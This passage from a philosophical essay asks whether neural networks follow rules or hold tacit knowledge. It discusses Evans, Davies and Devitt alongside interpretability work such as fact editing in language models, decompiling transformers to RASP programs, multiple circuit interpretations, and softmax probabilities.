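Davies also saw that patterns of loss could be misleading. He imagined a speaker who stores the meanings of the 100 sentences separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. Each cell needs two kinds of nutrient, supplied along the rows and columns, and loses its contents when the supply fails. One blockage therefore erases ten sentences that share a word. The speaker loses sentences just as Theory 2 predicts, although her memory is organised like Theory 1.

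According to Davies, the supply lines don't count as tacit knowledge because they are not sensitive to the information in the cells. Revision helps to show this, because this speaker would have to rewrite ten cells to change what she takes a to refer to, and the supply lines would not help. The blog post raises the question of why somebody couldn't invent a similar story in which revision is misleading too. Perhaps somebody could, but a story that reproduced the right patterns of learning, loss and revision together would need a mechanism very like the one Theory 2 describes.

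The same caution applies to networks. If researchers delete a component and the network can no longer answer any question about Paris, the component may contain what the network has learned about Paris, or it may supply something that many different answers need. Researchers can learn more by changing what the component contributes and checking whether the answers change correspondingly.

### Why a tacit rule is not a belief

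Evans denied that speakers believe the axioms of Theory 2, even unconsciously. Wright illustrates the argument with a rat that avoids a food that once made it sick. A person who believes a food is poisonous can use that belief in countless ways, such as keeping the food away from her family or eating tiny amounts to build up resistance. The rat just avoids the food, so saying that it believes the food is poisonous adds nothing to saying that the food made it ill and it now avoids it. A speaker's grasp of an axiom is even more limited, since the speaker uses it only to understand sentences that contain the word the axiom covers.

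The blog post concludes that such a state isn't knowledge, because it has no connection with the speaker's reasons or concepts. A deflationist can agree. The important claim is that 20 states, not 100, cause the speaker's responses, and this claim is the same whether or not we call the states knowledge.

Wright asked why we should use axioms about reference if the aim is to describe causes. We could instead keep the 100 axioms of Theory 1 and add plain causal statements, such as that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence containing the name *a*. He also noticed that Evans needed only 20 states for Theory 2's 21 axioms. No state corresponds to the combining axiom, because anyone who has the states for the names and the predicates is already disposed to combine them correctly.

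Miller's *Tacit Knowledge* (1997) defends Evans and Davies against Wright's criticisms. According to the blog post, Miller replies that a theory required to yield the meanings of sentences is a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms are about. Wright's alternative, however, suits a deflationary account. It lists what the speaker does and describes the causes, with no further relation between the speaker and a set of axioms. In Evans's speaker, the states for the words act together without a separate state for combining them. This also suits a deflationary account, because the Tortoise's puzzle already suggested that a system must be able to combine premises without consulting another premise about how to combine them.

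### Davies's conditions for networks

In 1990 Davies asked whether neural networks could have tacit knowledge of this kind. Céline Budding sets out his three conditions in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, using an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin":

- *Semantic description.* The inputs and outputs stand for something. Here they stand for landmarks and cities.
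- *Causal systematicity.* When several transitions from input to output share a pattern, one component is responsible for all of them. The network might have one component for every prompt about the Eiffel Tower and another for every prompt about the Brandenburg Gate.
- *Syntactic structure.* Inputs that are alike in meaning also share a physical property, and this property sets the right component going. "Syntactic" here has nothing to do with grammar.

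A network that had memorised every prompt separately could give the same answers, but it would not be causally systematic.

Davies thought networks generally fail the condition of syntactic structure. A symbolic program uses the same symbol for coffee every time. The networks he considered represented a word as a pattern across many units, and the pattern varied with the context. "Drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee" would produce different patterns for "coffee", with no property common to every mention of it. Without such a property, nothing ensures that the same component handles every mention.

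Taken strictly, this argument puts a network that generalises well in the same class as a look-up table, since neither has a single component triggered by a single property. That is hard to accept, because only the network can handle new inputs. Budding therefore weakens the condition. In a language model, words with similar meanings have similar embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent them. She argues that it is enough for inputs with similar meanings to lie close together, because this lets the network detect their similarity and send them through the same process.

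Closeness alone doesn't guarantee this. Prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Brandenburg Gate are also alike in many ways, but the network has to treat them differently. Transformers may, however, come closer to Davies's original condition than Budding suggests. In the standard design, a token starts with the same embedding wherever it occurs, apart from positional information, and the surrounding words affect it only in later layers. All prompts that contain the tokens for "Eiffel Tower" therefore share a property at the input. The weaker condition is needed for prompts that describe the tower without naming it.

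### Moving the Eiffel Tower

Whether a real language model is causally systematic is an empirical question. Budding's main evidence comes from experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They first tried to find where a model stores a fact, then tried to change it.

To locate the fact, they gave the model a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in", which it would normally complete with "Paris". They corrupted its internal activity until it no longer gave that answer, then restored the activity piece by piece to see which pieces brought "Paris" back. This method, causal tracing, pointed to the feedforward modules in the middle layers. In a transformer, these modules process each token separately, after attention has brought in information from other tokens.

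To change the fact, they treated one of these modules as a store of paired keys and values. The key is the module's input at the last token of the subject, here "Tower". The value is the module's output, which carries properties of the tower such as its location. They calculated a new value that would make the model answer "Rome", then changed the module's weights so that the old key produced the new value.

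If the model's answers to prompts about the tower's location have a common cause, the edit should change all of them and leave answers about other landmarks unchanged. If the model instead memorised each prompt separately, only one answer should change. Meng and colleagues found that their edits usually carried over to paraphrases and usually left unrelated facts unchanged, with exceptions in both cases. Budding takes this as preliminary evidence that some language models have tacit knowledge in Davies's sense.

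The edited item is a single fact, but it plays the same part as an axiom in Evans's language. "The name a refers to John" is also a single fact, and it counts as a tacit rule because it governs ten sentences. The location of the tower governs an open-ended set of prompts. It is still a much simpler rule than addition because the answer is always the same, so success in editing facts doesn't show that models have a common cause for every sum.

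In this case, Davies's condition requires only that the edit carry over to paraphrases. A stricter test is whether it also carries over to consequences. If the tower is in Rome, it is in Italy, and the Seine does not flow past it. A person who came to believe that the tower had moved would revise many such opinions, whereas Evans's tacit states don't interact with the speaker's beliefs. Budding gives an example of an edit with wider effects. When the new location is Berlin, the model's directions for walking to the tower lead past the Brandenburg Gate. If edits regularly had such effects, the edited state would begin to resemble a belief. If they rarely did, the model could still have a tacit rule, but it would cover only direct questions about where the tower is.

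The edit probably has some limits, because it works through a key that the tower's name triggers. A question such as "Which famous landmarks are in Rome?" doesn't contain the name, so the model may never use the altered value to answer it. In that case, the edit reveals the rule "given the tower, produce the city", and the model may need a separate cause to get from the city to the tower.

In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues raised a more serious challenge. They repeated the experiments and found that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where causal tracing had located the fact. Where a fact seems to be stored is therefore a poor guide to where an edit will succeed.

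One explanation is that the common cause extends over several layers, so researchers can interfere with it at any of many points. Budding leans towards this explanation. She notes that networks often have several layers doing similar work, and that Meng and colleagues may have been wrong to look for each fact in a single layer.

The other possibility is that the edit overrides whatever the model was doing before. The new value was calculated to produce "Rome", and a strong enough signal might produce it from many places in the model. The edited model would then have a common cause for "Rome", but this would not show that the original model had one for "Paris". It would show only that the prompts share a channel through which a new answer can reach the output. This is a weakness in the evidence, because the question was how the original model worked.

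Researchers can reduce the problem by using activity that the network itself produces. Wu and colleagues did this with their small transformer by copying activity from one ordinary run into another. Causal tracing has the same advantage because it restores the model's own activity, but the results of Hase and colleagues show that tracing and editing may not measure the same thing.

The language model that Budding discusses, GPT-J, dates from 2021 and is far weaker than today's models. She thinks it reasonable to assume that better models also have tacit knowledge, since they perform better. This argument is weak by itself, because better performance might come from a neater common cause or from a larger number of narrower ones. For the same reason, T5's success at copying strings did not establish that it had internalised a rule.

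### Whether a common cause is a rule-entity

Suppose further experiments confirm that one component of a model is responsible for all its answers about the tower's location. The component is part of the model's workings, consisting of weights and the activity they produce, so it is not a rule-entity. In the deflationary schema, the property P is that a single component produces the outputs the rule describes.

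P would be trivial if any shared component were enough, because the whole network is a common cause of all its outputs, and every part contributes to some set of outputs, however miscellaneous. So we have to state the rule first and then find a component that contributes to the cases the rule covers and to few others. This is why it mattered that the edits didn't affect other landmarks.

Michael Devitt distinguishes rules that a system embodies from rules that it represents. A mechanical adding machine embodies the rule for carrying if its gears are arranged so that a full turn of one wheel moves the next by one place. It would represent the rule only if some part of it stood for the rule, as a line of code does. In *Linguistics is not Psychology*, Devitt attributes to Chomsky the "Representational Thesis", that speakers represent the rules of their grammar in a special faculty of the mind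 and derive their intuitions about sentences from those rules. Devitt sees no good reason to believe this of ordinary speakers.

Devitt also distinguishes the rules that describe a system's products from the rules by which the system makes them. He calls the first structure rules and the second processing rules, and illustrates the difference with bee dances (Collins 2006, *Review of Ignorance of Language*). A returning bee's dance indicates the direction and distance of food. A biologist can work out how the movements relate to the food's location without knowing what happens in the bee's brain. The processing rules must "respect" the structure rules, meaning that the bee must somehow produce the right dances, but the two sets of rules needn't be the same.

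For Devitt, a correct grammar of English shows only that something in each speaker respects its rules. We need further evidence to tell whether the speaker embodies those rules or quite different ones. The same applies to a language model that writes grammatical English. Evans's and Davies's tests supply such evidence, and if a model passes them, we can say it embodies the rule. Wright reached a similar position by thinking about homing pigeons. A theorist could write a program that would guide a device home and then ask whether pigeons embody it, without supposing that they know what is in the program. He warned that philosophers urgently needed to clarify what "embody" means, and he saw no reason why each axiom should match a separate physical state.

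### Whether the component represents anything

The Eiffel Tower experiments seem to involve more than embodiment. Meng and colleagues overwrote a value, much as one might correct an entry in an address book, and it is natural to say that the value represents the tower's location. If it does, the network may contain an inner inscription after all.

Frances Egan's deflationary account of representation is one way to resist this conclusion. She accepts that scientists are right to look for structures in the brain and work out which mathematical functions they compute. But in her view, when scientists say that a structure represents a face or a location, they are adding an explanatory gloss that connects the mathematics to the ability they want to explain. There is no separate relation of representing for them to discover. For instance, a component that adds modulo 12 might keep track of hours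 in one machine and musical notes in another. The causal process would be the same in both, and only its surroundings and our interests would give us a reason to say that it is about time or music.

Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, develops a related view based on what scientists can do by talking about representation. Someone who found an unfamiliar computer on a beach might describe its electrical pulses as 1s and 0s and its circuits as logical operations. These descriptions help the finder use logic to model the machine's causal workings and predict what it will do. Researchers treat the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical relationships, in the same way, describing a pin in a slot in terms of an irregularity in the moon's motion. Richmond thinks we can understand why these descriptions are useful without settling whether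 the pin really represents the moon.

On either view, "this value represents Paris" is a good description of the edited module because researchers can use it to predict which answers will change and how. Using the description doesn't commit them to anything in the module besides numbers and their effects.

Realists object that this leaves out why the description works. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, agrees that machine-learning researchers use the word too freely, since they call almost anything between a network's input and output a representation. The remedy he proposes is a stricter standard. An internal state R of a system represents a feature z if it meets four conditions:

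- R carries information about z.
- The system can exploit that information.
- Exploiting it enables the system to behave reliably with regard to z, even when conditions change slightly.
- R plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Information here has a mathematical definition. It is the amount by which R reduces uncertainty about z:

I(R, z) = H(z) − H(z | R)

H(z) is the uncertainty about z, measured in bits, and H(z | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. Suppose half the prompts to Budding's imaginary network are about Paris and half about Berlin. Then H(z) is 1 bit. If R always differs between the two cities, no uncertainty remains, so R carries 1 bit of information about the city. If R indicates the right city 90% of the time, it carries about 0.53 bits. If R is the same for both, it carries none.

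Almost anything meets the information condition, because almost everything correlates with something. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses the map to find out about ink. The other conditions exclude such cases. They also exclude using the map only to mop up spilled milk, because that use doesn't depend on what the map is about. Yetman does not require the use to succeed, however. The map is still a map of Toronto even if someone always holds it upside down and gets systematically lost.

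Yetman argues that when a state meets all four conditions, saying that it represents something explains more than a list of physical causes would. A squirrel can reach a bird feeder by many routes, using its muscles differently each time. If it represents where the feeder is, one explanation covers all the routes. The value that Meng and colleagues edited is a plausible candidate for a representation by this standard, provided the original model used it to answer questions about the tower.

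The realist has a good case here, because if changing a state reliably changes behaviour in a way that corresponds to what the state supposedly represents, that is a fact about the system whether or not anyone finds the description helpful. But accepting this doesn't bring back a rule-entity. Yetman's four conditions all concern information, causes and behaviour, so a representation that meets them is part of the system's workings. Such a representation also need not represent the rule. The value in the module may represent the city where the tower stands, but the rule is that prompts about the tower's location get that city as their answer. A model can represent the city and still only embody the rule, because the arrangement of the weights brings up the value when the name appears and carries it to the output.

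## Programs recovered from trained networks

If a rule is only a description of how a network works, researchers should sometimes be able to derive it from the weights. They have done this for some small networks by rewriting the whole computation as a short program. These cases are the best support for the deflationary account, because the program comes from the network's weights.

The best-known early cases involved modular addition. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out by hand how a small transformer added modulo 113. During training, the network had learned to place each number at positions on several circles and combine the angles, although nobody had programmed it to use angles. With one circle and a modulus of 59, for example, the number 40 would be 40/59 of a full turn, and 30 would be 30/59. Together they make 70/59, which is one full turn and another 11/59, so the answer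 is 11.

Later that year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some networks use a different method for the same task. These networks average the two points and work from the midpoint instead of adding the angles. Like extensionally equivalent grammars, the two methods give the same answers, so researchers can tell them apart only by examining how the network works. These analyses took a lot of expert labour for each network, and they produced explanations in mathematical prose rather than runnable programs.

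### A programming language for transformers

In 2021 Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a programming language whose operations mirror the parts of a transformer. Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, use a dialect of it with three main operations:

- *Select* gives each position in the text a score for every position up to and including itself. It might give a high score to positions that hold the same token, or to the position just before.
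- *Aggregate* turns these scores into weights and takes a weighted average of the information at those positions. Select and aggregate together do the work of attention.
- *Element-wise operations* apply one function separately at each position, as a transformer's feedforward modules do.

A last operation, *project*, converts the results into a score for each possible output. If α(i, j) is the score that position i gives to position j, and w(j) is the information at j, then aggregate computes

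v(i) = Σⱼ a(i, j) · w(j), where a(i, j) = exp α(i, j) / Σₖ exp α(i, k)

Both sums run over the positions up to i. When all the scores are equal, the weights are also equal, and v(i) is a plain average.

That is enough to find the more common digit in a string of 0s and 1s:

1. Aggregate the tokens with equal weights, which gives each token's share of the text.
2. Use the shares of 0 and 1 as their output scores, and ignore everything else.
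3. Output the token with the higher score.

Suppose the text is a start marker, the digits 0 1 1 0 1, and a separator, after which the program should give its answer. At the separator, 0 has a share of 2/7, 1 has 3/7, and the start marker and separator have 1/7 each, so the program outputs 1. It would work the same way on a string a hundred times as long.

This suggested an explanation of length generalisation, which is success on inputs longer than any seen in training. Several researchers conjectured that transformers generalise this way on tasks that have short RASP programs. But a transformer that could run a short program may have learned to do the task another way. Earlier work had mostly avoided this problem by controlling how the network was made. Some researchers compiled RASP programs into weights, and Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained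 modified transformers designed to be readable as programs. Huang and colleagues instead tried to decompile ordinary transformers trained in the usual way, as a programmer might recover source code from finished software.

### From weights to a short program

The method begins with an exact translation of the transformer. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each position, and every layer adds to it, so the list is a sum of contributions, each of which took a particular path through the network. One contribution might be the identity of a token, carried forward by one attention mechanism in the first layer and another in the third. Huang and colleagues give each path its own variable and calculate the path's effect by multiplying the weights along it.

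One part of a transformer gets in the way of this. Layer normalisation rescales each list x by dividing by the list's own spread, so the effect of one contribution depends on all the others:

(x − mean) / spread × γ + β

Huang and colleagues assume that a constant can replace the division without changing the network's behaviour:

(x − mean) × γ′ + β

They prove that if this linear layer-norm assumption holds exactly, some program gives the same output as the network for every input, and anyone with the weights can write it down. In practice, they look for suitable constants and check how closely the altered network matches the original.

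The exact program is usually far too long to read. For a network with one layer and four attention mechanisms, it has 56 lines, but for one with four layers and four mechanisms in each, it has 16,201,616. In the researchers' count, the program starts with two variables, for tokens and positions, and each of these layers multiplies the number by ten, so the fourth layer starts with 2,000. Each of its four attention mechanisms can compare any variable with any other, which takes 4 × 2,000² = 16 million lines. A program this long is close to the one very complex rule that every network trivially follows.

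The next stage shortens the program by causal intervention. An algorithm tests whether a constant can replace the signal on each connection. A constant is the same for every input, so it carries no information about the input. The algorithm trains an adjustable gate on every connection, with a reward for keeping the outputs close to the original network's and for closing as many gates as possible. It begins with connections between large components and divides only the surviving ones into separate paths, so it never has to write out all 16 million lines.

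Huang and colleagues then try to replace what remains with simple operations from a library, such as "same token" or "previous position". In their published programs, this worked for 34% of the select operations, 30% of the projections and 19% of the feedforward operations. People have to interpret the rest by looking at the numbers or sample inputs and outputs.

A program counts as faithful if it matches the network on at least 90% of test inputs. To match on an input, it must make the same prediction as the network at every position the network was trained on. Huang and colleagues choose the shortest faithful program. They compare programs with the network's outputs rather than the correct answers, so they can recover a rule without first deciding which outputs are mistakes.

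However, the 10% tolerance affects which rule they recover. For the transformer that added modulo 59 with a few errors, ordinary modular addition and the function g, which includes those errors, would both pass a 90% test. The method would select addition because it is shorter, so the criterion has a built-in preference for simplicity. Making a program more readable can also reduce its accuracy. In one case, replacing learned operations with library ones reduced the match from 92% to 80%, although the average over all the decompiled networks stayed at 95%.

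### Which networks yield programs

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers, with one to four layers, on 28 tasks. Eleven were algorithmic, such as sorting numbers, copying a string, finding the most frequent letter and adding binary numbers. The other 17 were simple formal languages, for which the network had to mark every symbol that could come next. The training inputs had at most about 50 tokens, and the test inputs had up to 150. The table shows the result for the network that generalised best on each task.

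| Kind of task | Generalised to long inputs | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal language | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The programs were often very short. For the task of finding the most frequent letter, the 56-line program and the 16-million-line program both shrank to three lines, which do essentially what the example with 0s and 1s does.

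One of the formal languages consists of properly nested brackets, at most four deep. With a for an opening bracket and b for a closing one, aabb and abab belong to it, but aab does not, and neither does a string that opens five brackets before closing any. The recovered program has four lines:

1. Aggregate the tokens with equal weights, which gives the shares of a, b and the start marker.
2. Apply an element-wise operation to those shares.
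3. Use the results as output scores.
4. Permit every symbol whose score is high enough.

The element-wise operation determines which symbols can come next. No operation in the library matched it, so Huang and colleagues worked out what it does from sample inputs and outputs. It permits another *a* if the share of *a* minus the share of *b* is less than four times the share of the start marker. It permits *b* if *a* has the larger share, and it permits the string to end if the two shares are equal.

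After aab, for instance, the shares are 2/4 for a, 1/4 for b and 1/4 for the marker. The difference between the shares of a and b is 1/4, which is less than four times the marker's share (4/4), so another a is allowed. A b is also allowed, but the string may not end yet. After aaaa, the difference and four times the marker's share are both 4/5, so a fifth a is not allowed. Because there is always exactly one start marker, comparing with its share lets the network measure depth the same way at any length. The network only compares totals, whereas a grammar of the language would normally describe how brackets nest. In Devitt's terms, the grammar gives the structure rules and the recovered program gives the processing rules.

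Networks trained on the same task could differ greatly. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in each range of lengths for two networks that copied a string without repeated tokens and two that copied such a string backwards.

| Task and network | Up to 50 | 51–100 | 101–150 | Decompiled? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, 2 layers, 1 attention mechanism each | 100 | 100 | 99.1 | Yes |
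| Copying, 4 layers, 4 mechanisms each | 100 | 8.3 | 0 | No |
| Copying backwards, 2 layers, 1 mechanism each | 100 | 100 | 99.2 | Yes |
| Copying backwards, 2 layers, 4 mechanisms each | 100 | 40.7 | 0 | No |

In the program for copying forwards, each position first records which token came just before it. To continue the copy, the network then finds the earlier position whose recorded token matches the one it has just written. If the string is 14, 23, 6, 9 and the network has just written 23, it finds the 6, because 23 came before it, and writes 6 next. This works only because no token occurs twice. Other researchers had already found the same mechanism, called an induction head, in large language models. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to amount to one short program, but such models may contain short programs for particular tasks.

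Both forward-copying networks in the table fit the rule "copy the string" perfectly at the lengths they were trained on. They work differently, and the deflationist can describe this difference without adding a rule-entity to one of them. The test may have been unfair to the larger network, because its program also had to match its behaviour on long inputs, and that behaviour may have been chaotic. Huang and colleagues checked this with six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but much worse on the longest inputs. When they required a match only up to length 50, they could decompile three of the six. The method could not reduce the other three to short programs, even over the range where they were nearly perfect.

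The link between generalisation and short programs is only a strong tendency. Five of the networks for formal languages generalised but could not be decompiled, because the division in layer normalisation affected their outputs, so the method may have missed a program that was there. When Huang and colleagues retrained ten networks for each of eight tasks, they also decompiled at least three that did not generalise. The failure with binary addition is little evidence about networks that can add, because that network got only half of the sums right even at the lengths it was trained on.

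### Many explanations of one small network

A network that matches one short program may also match others. The results from the ten retrained networks are reassuring for some tasks. For the most frequent letter, pruning left seven different patterns of connections among the ten, but all ten yielded the same program, regardless of which parts of the network did the counting. On a harder copying task, seven networks yielded four different programs. This isn't a problem by itself, since different networks may follow different rules, but it would be more troubling if a single network followed several.

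Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes "one or the other, but not both", also known as XOR, from two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It has two hidden layers of three units. Several combinations of simpler logical steps give this result, including these two:

- (A or B) and not (A and B)
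- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Méloux and colleagues tried both of the usual ways to find out which combination the network used and where. The first is to look for a circuit, a part of the network that does the task by itself, and then interpret its units. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in all. The second is to start with a candidate algorithm and search for units that behave like its intermediate steps. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

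A made-up unit with two inputs, A and B, shows how one circuit can have so many interpretations. Suppose its activity is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. Describing the unit in logical terms requires deciding which values count as "on". With a threshold of 0.3 the unit computes "A or B", and with a threshold of 0.7 it computes "A and B". The later units limit which of these readings can be part of a consistent interpretation of the whole circuit, but several interpretations often remain.

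The median number of interpretations found by starting with circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two units to five. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, though only up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

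These totals overstate the disagreement about rules. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, and many of the 85 circuits may overlap or be redundant. Someone who wants to know which rule the network follows, but not where, can ignore those differences. The recovered RASP programs also leave them out, since they don't specify particular layers or units. But the two candidate algorithms do take different steps, and the same network matched both perfectly.

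### Mappings that can match anything

The tests that both algorithms passed come from the theory of causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which proposes the theory as a common language for this research, warns against "just-so" stories about networks that have nothing to do with their internal workings. Roughly, an algorithm abstracts a network if the network's internal states can be mapped to the algorithm's variables so that changes to the states and to the variables they map to have corresponding effects.

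The usual test is to copy activity from one run of a network into another, as Wu and colleagues did with their small transformer. Suppose a network receives two pairs of items and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches and another for the second. Given A A B B, it answers "yes", because both pairs match. A researcher runs the network on A C B B, takes the activity that supposedly records whether the first pair matches, and copies it into the run on A A B B. If the algorithm describes the network, the answer should change to "no". The score is the percentage of such swaps that have the predicted effect.

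The result depends on which mappings the researcher allows. The simplest mapping assigns each variable to particular units. Most researchers also allow linear mappings, which can assign a variable to a weighted combination of units. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without any restriction, and proved that every algorithm for a task then abstracts every network that does the task. The proof needs some further assumptions:

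- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to match the order of the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, the theorem holds because an unrestricted mapping can itself carry out the algorithm. The internal state still identifies the input, so the mapping can compute the value each variable should have. When someone changes a variable, the mapping can compute the new answer and give an internal state that produces it.

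Sutter and colleagues then tested whether this happens in practice by training powerful non-linear mappings. They used language models from the Pythia family and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm checked the order of the names and picked the right one. The mappings matched this algorithm perfectly to models whose weights were still random and which could not do the task. A model that cannot do the task cannot be following an algorithm for it, so a perfect score on this test is not enough to show that a network follows a rule.

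Two other results hint at how to tell a good match from an empty one. The mapping usually failed when the test sentences used names that had not occurred in training, which suggests that it had memorised names. Linear mappings, unlike the powerful ones, came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues were inclined to conclude that the model stores information linearly, but said they could not justify this formally. Researchers have good evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, so requiring linear mappings may rule out correct explanations along with empty ones.

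Decompilation is less exposed to this problem because Huang and colleagues derive their program from the network's weights rather than searching for a mapping that makes a chosen algorithm fit. They do some fitting later, when they train gates and constants and replace some of the feedforward operations. But the method failed on the larger copying network, which is part of the reason to take its successes seriously, since a method that could turn any network into any program would have succeeded there too.

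### Comparing networks without naming the rule

Perhaps we can say that two networks follow the same rule without identifying the rule. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva sample them by changing parts of a network that don't affect how it does the task. Each resulting variant should still have the same interpretation.

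Their test compares the internal activity of the networks. Two networks are close if a linear transformation can turn the activity of one into that of the other with little error. In each round, the test makes a variant of both networks and asks, for each network, whether it is at least as close to its own variant as to the other network. If s is the number of times the answer is yes in n rounds, the score is

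congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If the networks have the same interpretation, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time. Each round has two comparisons, so s/n is about 1 and the score is about 1. If each network is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose programs they already knew. They wrote six RASP programs by hand to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sorted the list and compared the result with the full sequence, and two counted to find duplicates. They turned each program into a transformer and made 100 variants of it, for a total of 600 networks, all at least 96% accurate. Networks built from the same program had high congruity. Networks built from different sorting programs had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another, but only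 0.01 with those built from counting programs. The test could therefore detect differences in method between networks that did the same task almost equally well.

They then compared models trained on text, using the task of completing sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Earlier studies had found that two sizes of GPT-2 did this in one way and Pythia models of many sizes did it in another. The congruity scores matched those findings, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. If such results hold up, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a large one.

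The evidence from the language models is weaker than that from the hand-written programs. Sun and Toneva made variants by changing components that the earlier studies had judged irrelevant, so the test isn't independent of those studies. Two of the Pythia models were also unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and it is unclear why. The scores have no fixed meaning across experiments, and no particular score marks the point at which two networks follow the same rule. Congruity between GPT-2 predicting ordinary text and GPT-2 naming parts of speech was 0.48, slightly higher than between two sorting programs.

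### One rule or several

Méloux and colleagues knew every weight in the XOR network and could compute its activity for any input. If two interpretations still fit equally well, no undiscovered part of the network can decide between them. Someone who believes in inner inscriptions might reply that multiple explanations only show the limits of our evidence. Chomsky said much the same about grammars, and Méloux and colleagues themselves point out that physicists have rival formulations of mechanics with identical predictions. But with the whole network known, either there is nothing more to decide, or there is a fact about the rule beyond the network's behaviour and workings. Such a fact would be a rule-entity, and a strange one, because it would make no difference to anything the network does.

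Non-uniqueness therefore fits the deflationary account, because if a rule is a description, there is no reason to expect only one. All six of Sun and Toneva's programs follow the rule for detecting complete lists. Four of them also follow the rule "sort, then compare", and each follows its own more detailed procedure. These descriptions differ in how much they specify, and they can all be true.

The drawback is that we can't always speak of *the* rule a network follows. For a unit like the one in the example, whether the XOR network computes "A or B" first depends on where somebody draws the line between on and off. Johnson's treatment of temperature scales suggests that we should believe whatever all the acceptable descriptions have in common. For the networks that find the most frequent letter, this may well include the three-line program, since ten separately trained networks all yielded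 it. For the XOR network, the shared content may be little more than the table of correct answers, in which case we can say only that the network's behavior fits the rule.

Property P must also specify which descriptions are acceptable. If any mapping is allowed, every algorithm is acceptable by Sutter and colleagues' theorem, and "follows rule R" gives no information about how the network works. To be useful, P must therefore include limits, such as requiring that the program be short, that the mapping be linear, or that the match hold for inputs that weren't used to find it. People choose these limits, and different limits can lead to different conclusions about the same network. But once the limits are chosen, whether a network meets them is a fact about the network. For example, of the two networks that copied every string of up to 50 tokens, only one passed the test that Huang and colleagues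 had set.

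## Why a probability model does not define a set of permitted outputs

Huang and colleagues trained their formal-language networks to mark every symbol that could come next, so it was clear which strings those networks permitted. Nobody trains a language model to do this. A language model works by implicit generation, meaning that its outputs come from learned weights and no stated rule defines which are permitted. The generable properties that worked so well for grammars depend on L(M), the set of strings that a model M can generate. Because a language model gives every possible next token a probability, we could define L(M) as the strings it has some chance of producing, but for almost any language model this set contains every string.

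### Every string is possible

The last step in a language model turns scores into probabilities. If z(v) is the score of token v, the standard formula, called softmax, is

P(v | text so far) = exp z(v) / Σᵤ exp z(u)

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. The proof that every string is possible takes two lines:

1. The exponential of any finite number is above zero, so the top and bottom of the fraction are both positive, and so is every token's probability.
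2. A finite string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, including that of the marker that ends the text, and a product of finitely many positive numbers is positive.

A softmax model trained only on strings of the form aⁿbⁿ can therefore still generate aab. Any two softmax models with the same vocabulary also have the same L(M), even if one is trained and the other has random weights. So whether a model can generate a string doesn't tell us whether the string conforms to a rule.

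Rounding creates an exception. In the common 32-bit number format, the smallest positive number is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so a token whose score is more than about 104 below the highest gets a probability of exactly zero. In one 16-bit format, a gap of about 17 is enough. The same weights can therefore permit different strings on different hardware, but this difference comes from the number format, not from a rule of grammar.

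Other formulas give true zeros. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) describes a family that includes softmax and an alternative called sparsemax, which subtracts a constant from every score, replaces negative results with zero, and chooses the constant so that the results add up to 1. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1.5 and 0, the constant is 1.25:

| Score | Softmax | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
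| 1.5 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.08 | 0 |

Softmax and sparsemax both favour high scores but penalise putting all the probability on a few tokens. Softmax's penalty becomes infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero, so every token keeps some probability (*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, 2026). Sparsemax's penalty has a finite slope there, so a sparsemax model can give some strings zero probability without anyone choosing a cut-off afterwards. Those strings are not necessarily the ungrammatical ones, and softmax remains the standard choice.

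### A cut-off for whole strings

A minimum probability for permitted strings does not reliably separate correct strings from incorrect ones. Suppose a correct string has 20 tokens, and at each step the model assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two correct options. The string's probability is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Suppose another string has two tokens, the first with a probability of 0.5 and the second an error with a probability of 1%. Its probability is 0.005, about 5,000 times higher, so any cut-off that permits the correct string also permits the incorrect one.

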